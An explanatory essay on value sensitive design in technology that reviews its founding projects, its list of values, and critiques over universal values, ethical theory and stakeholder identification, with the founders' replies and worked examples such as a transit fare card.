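# Critiques of Value Sensitive Design: Universal Values, Ethical Theory and Stakeholder Power

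## What is value sensitive design, and which of its claims drew criticism?

Value sensitive design is an approach that brings human values into technology design through theory, methods and worked projects. While they can still change a design, designers who follow it ask whom the technology will affect and what those people care about. Batya Friedman, a computer scientist and designer, developed it with colleagues from the 1990s onwards. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, the 2006 chapter by Friedman, Kahn and Borning that set the approach out in full, defines a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Their examples range from friendship to morning tea, but they focus on values with moral weight, such as privacy and fairness.

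### Where it came from

Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, trace the method to a 1992 paper by Friedman and Peter Kahn, a developmental psychologist. Friedman and Kahn analysed what agency people and machines have and what follows for moral action, and ended by calling for evidence on how people reason about morality. The method kept this pairing of philosophical analysis with psychology. Friedman first used the term in a 1996 magazine article and edited a book of essays the next year. The book's contents page, from CSLI Publications, lists a part called "Practicing Value-Sensitive Design", with chapters on workplace databases, a hardware switch and access to technology inside a communications company.

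In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where the three founded the Value Sensitive Design Lab. Friedman had trained at Berkeley under Elliot Turiel, and the 2006 chapter cites Turiel's research on moral development to support its most disputed claim.

Value sensitive design drew on computer ethics, whose scholars had analysed values such as privacy and trust, and on participatory design, a Scandinavian tradition that had brought workers into the design of the systems they would use. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a 2021 review, gives the UTOPIA project as the best-known example of participatory design. Friedman and colleagues credit both traditions but aim to go further. They want to influence a design from its earliest stage, and they extend their work beyond the workplace to homes, schools, commerce and public life. They also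 look beyond cooperation and democracy to all values, especially moral ones, and insist that designers consider people who never use the system.

### The working vocabulary

The approach has three kinds of investigation, and designers are supposed to go round them repeatedly.

Conceptual investigations work out which stakeholders stand to gain or lose, which values are at stake, and what a word like "trust" means in the project. Empirical investigations study people using any social science method, including interviews, surveys and heart-rate monitoring. Technical investigations examine an existing technology or build a new one. For example, blurring the picture on an office video link protects privacy better but shows colleagues less about who is in.

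A direct stakeholder uses the technology, while an indirect stakeholder is affected by it without using it. Patients are the standard example of indirect stakeholders. Designers of computerised medical records considered hospitals, insurers, doctors and nurses but gave too little thought to patients. One person can be both kinds of stakeholder. For example, a city planner who runs a traffic simulation is also affected by the resulting road.

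A value tension is a conflict in which a design that serves one value or group works against another. For example, an online calendar that shows everyone's appointments makes people accountable to their colleagues but makes privacy difficult. The 2006 advice is to treat such conflicts as constraints on the design space, and usually not as a choice of one value over the other. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, add that tensions can arise within a single person as well as between groups or nations.

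### Three cases

The 2006 chapter leans on three projects. One concerned cookies, the small files through which websites recognise a returning browser. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues started from a value, informed consent, and drew on the Belmont Report, the American guidelines for protecting human research subjects, to work out what consent would require online. They settled on five criteria:

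- disclosure: the user gets accurate information about benefits and harms
- comprehension: the user interprets it correctly
- voluntariness: nobody controls or coerces the choice
- competence: the user has the mental, emotional and physical capacity to consent
- agreement: the user has a clear chance to accept or decline, and can withdraw later

They then assessed Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against these criteria for the years 1995 to 1999. Cookies had become more visible over that time, but neither browser explained what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring, and the default in 1999 was still to accept them all. So the team modified the Mozilla browser. A sidebar showed each cookie as it arrived, red for third parties and green for the rest, and a click opened a tool for managing it. Evaluations along the way showed that people who face too many requests stop paying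 attention and click by rote. The five criteria didn't cover this problem, so the team added a sixth, minimal distraction. This is the clearest example of how findings from one of the three investigations can correct another.

In the second project, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues tested whether a screen could provide some of the benefits of a window. They put a high-definition camera on top of a university building and sent its live picture of a plaza and fountain to a 50-inch screen in an office below. In early results, the real window did more than the screen to help people recover from mild stress when they gazed for 30 seconds or more. The screen also showed people crossing the plaza, and *The Watcher and the Watched* (Friedman, Kahn and colleagues, 2006) reports two further studies of those passers-by.

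For the first, staff at a card table in the plaza surveyed 750 people, telling them that a screen in a nearby office was showing the scene live and that faces were recognisable. The main answers, in per cent:

| Survey answer | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display violates my privacy | 17 | 27 | 22 |
| I find it troubling | 17 | 31 | 23 |
| "Not all right" in an office with a window, same building | 19 | 28 | 24 |
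| "Not all right" in an apartment half a mile away | 37 | 59 | 47 |
| "Not all right" in an apartment in Tokyo | 35 | 57 | 46 |
| "Not all right" in millions of homes worldwide | 33 | 54 | 43 |

Friedman and colleagues conclude that a majority upheld some degree of privacy in public, but that depends on how one counts. 45% of people accepted all seven possible locations for the screen. The other 55% did not, and Kahn gave the same figure in the University of Washington's *When it comes to privacy, gender matters* (2006). But fewer than a quarter called the camera that was actually running a violation when asked about it directly. The sample was also young (56% were between 18 and 25) and came from one campus.

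Being viewed from a single nearby apartment bothered people slightly more than being viewed from millions of homes around the world. One interviewee said a viewer in Tokyo was "not quite as creepy as the guy on University Ave." because the viewer in Tokyo could not come over.

The second study consisted of interviews with 120 people in four groups of 30, each half men and half women. One group was in the plaza. The other three sat in the office, one facing the live screen, one the real window and one a closed curtain. The last two groups had to imagine the screen. At most one of the 15 men watching the live screen objected to any given location of the seven, while between 27% and 53% of the 15 women watching it objected, depending on the location. Women in the plaza answered much the same way. Men in the plaza and men who only imagined the screen objected more than men watching it. With only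 15 men and 15 women in each group, one person changes a percentage by about seven points, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the differences among the men and between the sexes at the screen were statistically significant. Most of these differences would not have appeared if only office workers had been interviewed.

UrbanSim, the third project, is a simulation that Paul Waddell, Borning and colleagues built to forecast how a city will grow over twenty years or more under different policies. Its stakeholders have conflicting priorities, including walkable neighbourhoods, room for business expansion, property rights and short commutes. The team committed itself to fairness, accountability and democracy as values the software should support outright. It left all other values to the stakeholders, and the software was not to favour or exclude any of these in advance. Users pick from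 a large set of indicators, such as acres of rural land lost each year or the split between car and transit trips, and compare policies by the ones they care about.

These commitments required extra technical work. The simulation had to model the city on a finer grid than car traffic alone would need, so that it could treat walking and driving fairly. The team published the source code and tested the model against historical data to earn credibility. They started the model with 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, and compared its forecast for 1994 with what had happened. The correlation for the distribution of jobs was 0.917, allowing for misses of one grid cell.

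### The list of values

Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003), in *Value Sensitive Design*, a draft of the later chapter, printed twelve values that often come up in system design. Friedman and Kahn also gave twelve in a handbook chapter that year, the version that critics usually cite. Courtesy joined the list in 2006. In shortened form:

| Value | What it means |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | Physical, material and psychological well-being |
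| Ownership and property | A right to possess, use, manage, profit from and bequeath a thing or information |
| Privacy | A person's claim to decide what others may learn about him or her |
| Freedom from bias | No systematic unfairness to individuals or groups |
| Universal usability | Everyone can use information technology successfully |
| Trust | Expectations between people who can show good will, feel vulnerable and suffer betrayal |
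| Autonomy | The ability to decide, plan and act towards one's own goals |
| Informed consent | Agreement that meets the five criteria of the cookie project |
| Accountability | One can trace an action to the person or institution behind it |
| Identity | A person's sense of who he or she is over time, through continuity and change |
| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind |
| Environmental sustainability | Meeting present needs without compromising future generations |
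| Courtesy (from 2006) | Politeness and consideration |

The authors acknowledge that some of the twelve values in the 2003 draft overlap, but list them separately because each has its own literature. They also acknowledge that the list is not comprehensive ("Perhaps no list could be") and name compassion, humour, friendship and a dozen other values they left out. Nine of the twelve, from human welfare to accountability, come largely from moral theories about duties and consequences. The authors chose the other three, identity, calmness and sustainability, because they bear on system design.

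Friedman and colleagues changed their description of the list more than the list itself. In 2003 they suggested that the twelve values have "a distinctive claim on resources in the design process". By 2006 they had dropped that phrase and called the table of values a heuristic for suggesting values to consider, "definitely not intended as a complete list".

### The three commitments that critics attacked

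The best-known claim, from the 2006 chapter, is that "certain values are universally held", although their expression varies with culture and period. For example, Inuit families maintain some forms of privacy inside an igloo by convention, without separate rooms. The authors say that describing a value more abstractly makes it look more universal, while describing it more concretely reveals more variation. The 2003 draft already contains all this. By 2006 the authors had added two limits: the proposition is empirical and "not a philosophical one", and it covers only some values, since others clearly belong to particular cultures. They do not say that the values in their table are the universal ones, and they do not list the universal ones separately.

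Critics also objected that the approach has no ethical theory of its own. Friedman and colleagues count anything that concerns fairness, justice, human welfare or virtue as moral. They allow for three rival families of ethical theory without choosing among them: deontology, which starts from duties and rights; consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. In the chapter, they treat whether a moral value should outweigh a non-moral one as a question for each project's conceptual investigation. When a design can serve one value only by hindering another, they recommend a good deal of discussion among stakeholders. Eleven years later, Friedman and colleagues still wrote that how to balance competing values "is not obvious".

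The remaining commitment is to let designers work out who the stakeholders are. Under the 2006 instructions, designers systematically identify both classes of stakeholder, give priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat, and find advocates for those, such as young children, who may not be able to represent themselves. The chapter discusses power only briefly, noting that low-level employees may have no control over a system whether or not they use it, and referring readers to participatory design for ways of making power more equal. In the plaza study, for example, the researchers asked themselves "who else would be affected", and one group "seemed obvious". By 2017 Friedman and colleagues were asking designers to justify both whom they include and whom they leave out.

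### The critics, 2007 to 2012

Albrechtslund began the philosophical criticism in *Ethics and Technology Design* (2007), objecting that the approach does not specify which values and ethical theories it stands for. In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche worried that its list of values would put researchers' values ahead of those of the people they study. In *What Values in Design?* (2011), Manders-Huits called for an explicit ethical theory. Yetim proposed one the same year in *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design* and criticized how designers identify stakeholders. In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012), Muller and Borning, a co-author of the 2006 chapter, argued that the approach had claimed too much, including about universal values.

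Janet Davis and Lisa Nathan, who took their doctorates with the founders of the approach, later sorted the objections into four groups: universal values; ethical commitments; stakeholder participation and the emergence of values; and voice. "Emergence" is the view that values should come out of work with stakeholders, whereas researchers using the 2006 method begin with their own analysis. "Voice" is the extent to which a published project presents participants and researchers as distinct people with their own views.

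## Are any values universal, and should designers start from a list?

"Universal values" can refer to two different claims. Descriptive universality is the empirical claim that people in all cultures hold certain values. Moral universality is the claim that certain values have moral standing whether or not a given person or group holds them. Neither implies the other. If anthropologists found that every society favours relatives over strangers, that would not give designers a reason to build favouritism into hiring software. And someone can believe that privacy matters in a hospital even if nobody there, including the patients, has ever thought about it.

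The 2006 sentence about "universally held" values is a descriptive claim, which Friedman and colleagues called a psychological proposition. Elsewhere in the same chapter, they wrote that values "depend substantively on the interests and desires of human beings" within a culture, wording that a defender of moral universality would be unlikely to use.

Friedman and Kahn made a different argument in their 2003 handbook chapter. They wrote that by including the twelve values "we highlight their ethical status", and they inferred from that status that the values have a claim on a project's resources. This argument rests on the values' moral standing rather than on how many people hold them, so it would work just as well if only a minority cared about environmental sustainability. The list would also be a poor inventory of what all cultures value, since no society could have cared about universal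 usability before information technology existed.

Turiel, whose research the 2006 chapter cites for the descriptive claim, separates moral, conventional and personal judgements. People justify moral judgements by appeal to justice, fairness, rights or welfare. Conventional judgements concern the shared habits that keep social life running smoothly, and personal ones concern matters that each of us may settle alone. In their 2019 book, Friedman and colleagues repeat an example that Friedman used in 1997. Most people in Western societies think that wearing a bathrobe is a personal choice, but many would morally condemn a mourner who wore one to a dignitary's funeral, because it shows disrespect.

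Examples like this make the descriptive claim easier to believe but less useful. Respect may well matter everywhere, but a designer needs to know more than that to decide what to build. Value sensitive design projects haven't done much to test the claim, either. By the 2019 book's own account, researchers have mostly worked with people in Western and urban settings.

### The case against starting from a list

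Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche raised three objections to value sensitive design in 2009, and the problems they described make one another worse. They thought that a printed list favours the values already on it, and that designers get too little guidance on which empirical tools to use. They also objected to designers analysing values conceptually before finding out what people care about.

A team that works in this order has to name some values before it has met anyone, and the list is the obvious place to find them. It then writes interview questions about those values. Since the team can use any social science method, nothing directs it to choose one that would let participants raise other values.

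The 2006 chapter partly supports this reading. Friedman and colleagues suggest using empirical work to learn how stakeholders "apprehend individual values" and how they rank competing ones. Both questions require somebody to have already named the values. The chapter also describes designers building systems to support values "identified in the conceptual investigation".

Designers are meant to repeat the three investigations, but Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche did not think this would correct a poor start, because the first round shapes what researchers look for in the later ones. The cookie project, the clearest case of iteration in the 2006 chapter, partly supports their view. The team learned something new from its evaluations, but the lesson became one more criterion for informed consent, the value they had started with. It is harder to see how the team would have learned from the same cycle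 that users cared more about something else.

They proposed starting from people's own accounts instead. They presented three studies that used photo elicitation, a technique in which interviewer and participant talk through photographs, often ones the participant has taken, so the topics come largely from the pictures. One study was about homeless people's experience of mobile phones and transit fare cards. Another was about what members of the public believed about RFID tags, small radio chips that let a reader identify an object at a distance. The third used scrapbooks with older homemakers.

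The fare card shows why the order might matter. Suppose a transit authority replaces tokens with electronic cards, and its design team starts from the list. The team immediately identifies privacy as a concern, because a card can record where its holder has travelled. It then asks riders whether they mind the records and how long the authority should keep them.

A homeless rider could answer both questions sensibly without mentioning how the card affects an ordinary day, such as whether a shelter can still hand out single fares, whether one rider can give an unused trip to another, or what happens to the balance when the card is stolen. A second round of interviews would probably make the questions about records more precise, but shared fares would come up only if somebody happened to mention them. If the team instead asked the rider to photograph a day and explain the pictures, the card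 would appear, if at all, as part of getting to a meal, a job or a friend.

Once the rider has explained all this, though, the values involved fit the list fairly well. Getting to a meal is a matter of human welfare, and giving away a fare is at least partly a matter of ownership. Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche grant that many local values correspond to values on the list, and their RFID study found mostly listed values. This is a problem for the view that the list keeps designers from noticing what people care about.

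The list's definition of human welfare is so broad that it is hard to think of a complaint about a fare card that it wouldn't cover. With categories this broad, researchers can match almost any finding to a listed value afterwards, so a successful match doesn't show that the list would have led them to it.

None of the three studies compared starting from the list with starting from discovery. To show that the list does harm, someone would have to give two teams the same technology and the same population, start one team from the list and the other from photographs, and then compare the values they found and the designs they produced. The studies do show that researchers can start with discovery and learn a good deal from it. That is a decent reason to try it, especially with people whose lives differ a lot from the designers' own, but it doesn't show how much a list-first team would have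 missed.

### An author of the claim asks for less

In 2012, Borning and Muller discussed both the list and the universality claim, which Borning had helped to make. They asked for restraint about the claim because they thought overclaiming discouraged other researchers from adopting and adapting the method. A designer who doubts that any values are universal may reasonably wonder whether the method suits them.

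Their first proposal was to temper the universality claim and make the approach pluralistic about values. If designers assume universal values, someone has to decide which ones they are, and may impose them on everybody else. But designers who treat all values as local have little basis for criticizing a community whose values include keeping some of its members silent. A pluralistic method leaves researchers to take a position and defend it. That doesn't resolve the philosophical problem, but a design method probably doesn't need to.

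The second proposal was to put lists of values in context, both the existing list and later ones. For example, two American academics drew up the 2003 list when values got little attention in system design, and they used mostly theories of duties and consequences. A reader who knows this can treat the list as the product of a particular time and tradition and guess where to look for omissions.

The question was still open when researchers met in Leiden in 2016 to set an agenda for the field. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) presents the results. Ian King and Annuska Zolyomi, who wrote the challenge on framing and prioritizing values, ask whether a value needs universal adoption to be meaningful, and whether its importance depends on the size of the group that holds it. The descriptive claim doesn't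 help answer either question. A designer who knows that only a small religious minority holds a value still has to decide whether the value deserves protection.

King and Zolyomi also show how easy it is to confuse the two issues. They introduce the 2003 list as a possible starting list of universal values, then insist in the next sentence that it was "certainly not a universal set". They also mention that Burmeister, Weckert and Williamson proposed adding freedom to the core values after studying older people in Australia. Such an addition is sensible for a working list, which ought to grow as researchers meet new groups, but would be strange for an inventory of what everyone already holds.

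### The founders' replies

Friedman and Hendry answered the critics in 2019. In response to the charge of favouritism, they explain that when Friedman and Kahn wrote "they have a distinct claim on resources", the word "they" meant human values in general, not just the twelve on the list. Friedman and Hendry call the original wording "unfortunately ambiguous".

It takes some effort to read the sentence that way, because up to that point it has been about "these values", the ones the authors say they are including, and "they" follows directly. Critics who thought it meant the listed values were reading it as most people would. The correction matters for anyone using the method now, since it withdraws any special claim for the twelve listed values, but it can't show that earlier readers misread the text.

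The case for keeping a list at all is stronger. Friedman and colleagues concede the main risk, that a list may privilege the values on it and the groups who see themselves reflected in it. They also accept that stakeholder groups could draw up their own lists. But they argue that without a list, every project would have to find and define its values from scratch, and designers would lose a chance to establish that at least some human values should be considered. The first point still holds, because a team that needs a working definition of trust gains something from one that other researchers have already debated. The second had more force in 2003, when a designer who raised privacy or autonomy might have had to justify doing so.

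They compare the dispute to Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's disagreement over the capabilities approach, which judges how well people live by what they are able to do and be. Nussbaum endorses a well-defined list of capabilities and wants every country to write it into its constitution. Sen has been vaguer, but his commentators take him to think that each group should select and weigh capabilities for itself. Value sensitive design falls between the two because its proponents offer a list but tell designers they needn't stick to it. That disclaimer doesn't settle whether designers feel free to depart from the list, which depends on their habits.

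Friedman and colleagues say they are "hesitant to be overly prescriptive" about empirical tools, and that researchers may use any reasonable social science method that suits the project and its stage. This is a fair defence against a demand for one compulsory method, but Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche had complained about inadequate guidance, which can be offered without making any method compulsory. The book provides more guidance than this reply suggests. It describes 17 methods that researchers invented or adapted for value sensitive design. It also lists eliciting values as a topic for further work, and calls for methods that let people express what matters to them by drawing, gesturing or making things as well as by talking. Photo elicitation would fit well among these methods.

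The book's bluntest reply is about the order of work. Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche thought the method required designers to begin with a conceptual investigation, and a footnote in the book calls this "an error". Designers may begin with any of the three investigations. The book lists projects that started with empirical work, including one with homeless young people, and others that started with a technology.

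So no rule requires a project to begin with a conceptual investigation, and any critics who thought otherwise were wrong. But the same book says that many projects do begin with one, as does its own idealised account of a project, so the objection still applies to the usual practice. The Leiden participants seem to have taken it seriously, because one of the questions they left open was how researchers can work with stakeholders early in a project to discover their values.

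### Does the nudge bring universality back?

Friedman and colleagues write that value sensitive design "does not articulate a definitive answer" on universal values. But they add that it nudges designers towards human well-being, dignity and justice, which they call "values of a universal nature".

The nudge is supposed to come from four commitments. Designers count whatever matters to people as a value, and pay particular attention to moral concerns. They consider direct and indirect stakeholders and treat both as legitimate. They represent tensions between values and deal with them by appropriate means. They also consider how technology and social structures change together. A team that works this way has to keep asking who will benefit, who will be harmed and whose interests matter more. The authors think these repeated questions will lead the team to focus on people's well-being and dignity.

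This restores a kind of universality, but a different kind from the one in the 2006 chapter. The four commitments require designers to count everyone whom a technology significantly affects, which the book explicitly describes as extending "human dignity and moral standing" to those people. The commitments don't depend on any finding about what all cultures believe. Suppose a client holds that migrant workers' interests don't count, and the workers' neighbours agree. A designer who follows the method must still treat the workers as stakeholders. This requirement is a moral claim that holds whether or not anyone involved in the project accepts it.

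This moral minimum is also thin. The commitments identify whose interests designers should consider, but give little guidance on how much weight each interest should get or what dignity requires in a particular design. Designers could follow all the steps and still decide against the workers. But a moral minimum seems easier to defend than either a universal list or complete neutrality. It also leaves plenty of room for local values, because a designer can insist that everyone affected counts without deciding in advance what those people care about. The authors decline to answer the question about universal values but then give part of an answer, and they would do better to say plainly that they hold this minimal view.

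### What design teams report doing

Iteration can guard against a bad start only if teams do it. Winkler and Spiekermann reviewed 17 projects that had applied value sensitive design to technologies other than AI, and only four explicitly reported any iteration. They also found that the most common sequence was conceptual work followed by empirical work, the order Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche had objected to.

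Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, report those results and add their own review. They searched the abstracts of published research for the phrase "value sensitive design", found 474 studies, and kept 37 that applied at least one of the three investigations to an AI system. Of these, 34 included conceptual work, 21 included all three investigations, and one reported repeating a design phase.

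The reviewers also trace where the values came from. They call a value top-down if researchers took it from the literature or their own moral outlook, and bottom-up if it emerged from empirical observation. Most of the listed values, including human welfare and freedom from bias, were mainly top-down, while autonomy and trust were fairly evenly split between the two. Autonomy appeared in 17 of the 37 studies and privacy in 15. Universal usability, though also on the list, appeared in none.

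Researchers also went beyond the list, working with values such as justice, reliability and transparency. Some adapted familiar values to the setting, as in a study of teenagers' safety online that dealt with "teen autonomy" and "teen privacy". The numbers do support the worry about sequence, though. In most of these projects, researchers seem to have decided what the values were before they asked many people, and then reported no second round in which those values could change.

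There are reasons to be careful with the figures. Teams may iterate without reporting it, particularly when a journal article has to present a finished design. The count of one also seems to rest on a strict definition of iteration, since Cociancig and Heuer describe several studies that refined prototypes after feedback from users or designers. They also left out studies that extended the method or made it part of a new methodology, so the review may well have excluded any researchers who followed the 2009 critics and rebuilt the process around discovery. Cociancig and Heuer still recommend starting with conceptual work, because they think the rest builds on it, but they want much more iteration afterwards.

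## Can designers settle value conflicts without an ethical theory?

A team can find out everything that matters to the people a technology affects and still not know what to build, because some of those values will conflict. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits thought that value sensitive design gives designers too little help at this point. Her article *What Values in Design?*, which came out online in 2010 and in print in 2011, treats the approach as the leading candidate for bringing moral values into technology, and then finds five faults with it:

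- It has no clear method for identifying stakeholders.
- It is obscure how the empirical work and the conceptual work fit together.
- Designers who use facts about people to decide which values to build in risk committing the naturalistic fallacy.
- It is unclear what a value is, and what it takes to realise one in a design.
- There is no explicit ethical theory for dealing with trade-offs.

Friedman and her co-authors count whatever people consider important in life as a value. Manders-Huits wanted a way to tell "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims" (quoted in Jacobs and Huldtgren's 2018 paper, *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*). Albrechtslund's 2007 objection about unspecified values and theories is closely related. The founders do single out moral matters, but by topic, such as fairness. Someone who thinks it only fair that he should pay less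 than everyone else is raising a question of fairness, but his view may still be a whim.

In 2006, Friedman and colleagues held that a technology's features make some values easier to serve, but that its actual use depends on people's goals. A screwdriver, for example, can also be used as a poker. A designer who wants to know whether a product protects privacy therefore has to decide whether to judge its features or what people do with them.

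The 2006 method has researchers study how stakeholders rank competing values and work out conceptually how designers ought to make trade-offs, but it includes no rule for cases where the two answers differ. One of the chapter's examples is a notification service for office groups that puts a person's desire for privacy above colleagues' desire to know what that person is doing. Friedman and colleagues say that the software implements this ranking, but they don't explain why privacy should come first or what the designer should do if most of the office would prefer otherwise.

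Manders-Huits had met these difficulties in two attempts to bring ethics into technical design teams, which she and Zimmer reported in *Values and Pragmatic Action* (2009). According to *Ethics and Values in Design*, they had trouble with competing values, with the role of the team's advocate for values, and with justifying any particular framework. Manders-Huits later proposed that projects have an explicit and justified ethical starting point and attend openly to their value aims and assumptions. A starting point can be explicit without being justified, since a team can state its principles without being able to defend them to anyone who doesn't already share them.

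### One survey and three ways to read it

In a hypothetical case, a transit authority asks 100 riders whether its new fare cards should log every journey to stop fraud. Eighty say yes, and twenty say no because they fear being tracked.

The authority now knows how many riders hold each view, but the answers don't show whether the majority of 80 is entitled to decide for the other 20. Nor do they show whether the fear of being tracked is a preference, like wanting softer seats, or a claim that other riders have to respect.

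Someone who wants to maximise welfare would need to know how much each rider gains or loses. Suppose that less fraud would let the authority cut fares by $2 a month for each of the 100 riders, a total gain of $200. If being tracked is as bad for each of the 20 as losing $5 a month, their losses come to $100, and the authority should log journeys. It shouldn't if being tracked is as bad as losing more than $10 a month, because their losses would then exceed the $200 gain. The 80–20 split can't settle the question because it doesn't show how much anyone minds.

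Someone who starts from rights would ask whether riders have a right to travel unwatched. If they do, the 80 can agree to have their own journeys logged but can't agree on behalf of the 20, and this would hold even if the split were 99 to 1. The authority would have to offer a card without logging. It would also need another way to catch fraudsters, since they would presumably choose that card.

A capability theorist would ask what riders can actually do under each design. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes being able to move freely from place to place. If some of the 20 are hiding from violent former partners and would stop taking the bus because of logging, it takes that ability away from them, and protecting them comes first. If all 20 would complain but travel as before, the objection is weaker. And if fraud costs so much that the authority is about to cancel its night buses,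 logging might preserve more freedom of movement than banning it would.

The choice of theory can change the decision, and it also changes what the authority needs to find out. A welfare-maximiser needs to know how strongly people feel, while a capability theorist needs to know who would stop travelling. With a theory, a team at least knows which facts to look for, and this is the best reply to the complaint that it is unclear how the two kinds of work fit together.

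Designers can also change the design so that nobody has to choose between the values, an option that moral philosophers tend to overlook. In one of the interviewing examples in the 2006 chapter, an older person is happy for family members to know that someone is visiting, but not who. A system that shows only that a visitor is there would satisfy both sides.

*Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* (Kozlovski, 2022) describes a survey method for finding such solutions. Designers look for "value dams", which are features that even a small group strongly opposes, and "value flows", which are features that a large share of people want because of their values. Miller and colleagues used the method on a code-sharing platform, where they logged how often people used each piece of code but not who searched for what. The transit authority might similarly flag a card that appears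 in two distant stations within minutes, and delete everything else.

This method helps designers settle value conflicts without an ethical theory. But the rule that a few strong objectors can block a popular feature is itself a moral principle, and a welfare-maximiser would reject it, so designers who use the method take an ethical position whether or not they state it.

### Did the founders commit the naturalistic fallacy?

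In this debate, the naturalistic fallacy means inferring what people ought to value from the fact that they do value it. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, uses discrimination to show that what people find important can differ from what is morally valuable. Jacobs and Huldtgren see the naturalistic fallacy in the 2006 claim about universally held values. They argue that even if the claim were true, it wouldn't show that anyone should hold those values.

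In defining "value" in their 2006 chapter, Friedman and colleagues name the naturalistic fallacy and reject it, writing that "is" does not imply "ought". In the next sentence, however, they say that values depend on human interests and desires. What people desire is also a fact about them. "Interests" is more ambiguous, and they don't say which of two things they mean by it. If it means whatever people happen to want, values do seem to follow from psychology after all. If it means what is good for people, the sentence already contains a moral judgement, and there is no fallacy.

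Neither the cookie team nor the UrbanSim team derived its main values from a survey. The cookie team took its idea of consent from the Belmont Report, and the UrbanSim team chose its three core values without first checking whether the people of Oregon supported them.

The plaza study comes closer to the fallacy. The researchers found that men and women gave different answers, and concluded that future designs "need to be responsive" to the ways in which men and women perceive harms. That conclusion requires a further premise, that designers ought to respond when people perceive a harm. Most readers would accept that premise here, which may be why the researchers didn't state it. But it isn't always true, since some people perceive a harm when a family of another religion moves in next door.

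The charge is more useful as a warning than as a description of the chapter. Manders-Huits, and later Jacobs and Huldtgren, wrote of a risk, and a team does run that risk if it treats its interview findings as final.

### The case for a mid-level theory

Jacobs and Huldtgren argue that designers should use a mid-level ethical theory, a set of principles more specific than utilitarianism or Kantian ethics but more general than a verdict on one case. They think theories like utilitarianism and Kantian ethics are too abstract to settle practical questions. Designers could instead compare a new case with one that people have already settled, but they would still need a principle to decide which similarities count, because any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others.

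Their first example of a mid-level theory is Beauchamp and Childress's theory for medicine, which has four principles: respect people's autonomy, avoid harm, do good and be just. Each creates a duty that holds unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger duty. Designers apply a principle by specifying who must do what, to whom, when and by what means. For the fare card, respect for autonomy might become "the authority may not link a journey to a named rider without that rider's consent". If two specified principles still conflict, designers have to weigh them against each other.

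Jacobs and Huldtgren see two main advantages. First, people who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often agree on principles at this level. A Kantian and a utilitarian, for example, can both accept respect for autonomy and continue with the project. Second, specified principles give guidance in concrete cases. Jacobs and Huldtgren add that the theory must be simple enough for a team without expert ethicists to use.

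They also report the main criticism, that people rank, specify and balance the same principles very differently, but still conclude that mid-level theories show designers how to make trade-offs better than the alternatives do. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the criticism. Two members of the transit team might accept all four principles and still disagree about whether autonomy outweighs justice to the riders who pay. The team went looking for a theory because it needed to know how much autonomy matters, and agreeing on the principles doesn't settle that.

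According to Jacobs and Huldtgren, theorists often select their principles after examining people's considered moral judgements in a field. Those judgements are also beliefs people happen to hold, although they have thought about them first. That reflection surely matters, but if it is what sets these judgements apart, stakeholders who have argued a question through carefully could supply some of it too.

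Specifying principles is still worthwhile. Once the transit authority has written down its rule about named riders, anyone can ask why consent matters for names but not for card numbers. A written rule is more useful than the 2006 advice to have a good deal of discussion, because it gives people something specific to discuss.

### Theories in use

Aimee van Wynsberghe built a version of value sensitive design for healthcare robots on care ethics, which starts from relationships between people who give and receive care. As Kozlovski describes it, the framework has four moral elements:

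- attentiveness: noticing that someone needs care
- responsibility: taking on the task of meeting the need
- competence: doing it well
- responsiveness: paying attention to how the person receives the care

Designers apply values such as attentiveness and competence to a particular setting, a practice such as lifting or feeding, the people involved and the type of robot. This is much more specific than telling a team to promote human welfare. But suppose a robot lifts patients more safely than a nurse, who used to notice bruises while lifting them. Using the robot would then improve competence and reduce attentiveness. The framework helps the team see what it would lose, but the team must still decide whether to use the robot.

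In *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020), Jacobs uses Nussbaum's ten capabilities as the source of moral guidance. She wanted, among other things, to stop designers from following stakeholders' values without asking whether people ought to hold them. A list of capabilities with independent moral standing solves that problem, but it is also a new universal list, which Jacobs has to defend as a moral claim. Nussbaum wants everyone to reach a minimum level of every capability, so designers know whom to help first, but not what to do when they can't get everyone to the minimum.

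Others have tried different ethical foundations. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* (2020) combines capabilities with a procedural ethics, which focuses more on how people identify and rank values than on choosing the values in advance. Umbrello, in *Combinatory and Complementary Practices of Values and Virtues in Design*, describes a more drastic proposal from Reijers and Gordijn, who abandoned value sensitive design's toolkit and built on virtue ethics.

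Kozlovski thinks all such attempts miss something, because some conflicts have no single best answer. His main example comes from Taebi and Kloosterman, who compared three nuclear reactor designs on safety, security, sustainability and economic viability. None was best on all four. In Kozlovski's simplified version, one reactor scores 8 on security and 4 on sustainability, and another scores 3 and 9. The two scores are in different units, and there is no way to convert one into the other. If 3 is unacceptably low for security, the first reactor is better. Without such a constraint, it may be that neither reactor is better and that they aren't equally good either.

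There is a standard argument for that last possibility. If the reactors were exactly equal, raising the second one's sustainability from 9 to 9.1 would make it better than the first. Few people would think that such a small change settles the matter, so the two were probably never equal. Philosophers who follow Ruth Chang say that such options are "on a par". If they are right, a team could reasonably choose either reactor, and a theory that always produced one winner would be more precise than the values allow.

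Parity describes some hard choices well, but a team tired of arguing could also use it as an excuse to stop. The fare card probably isn't a case of parity if logging would keep frightened people off the buses. Before a team can call two options on a par, it has to establish that neither is unacceptable, which requires moral standards of some kind.

### What happens when people use moral philosophy to look for values

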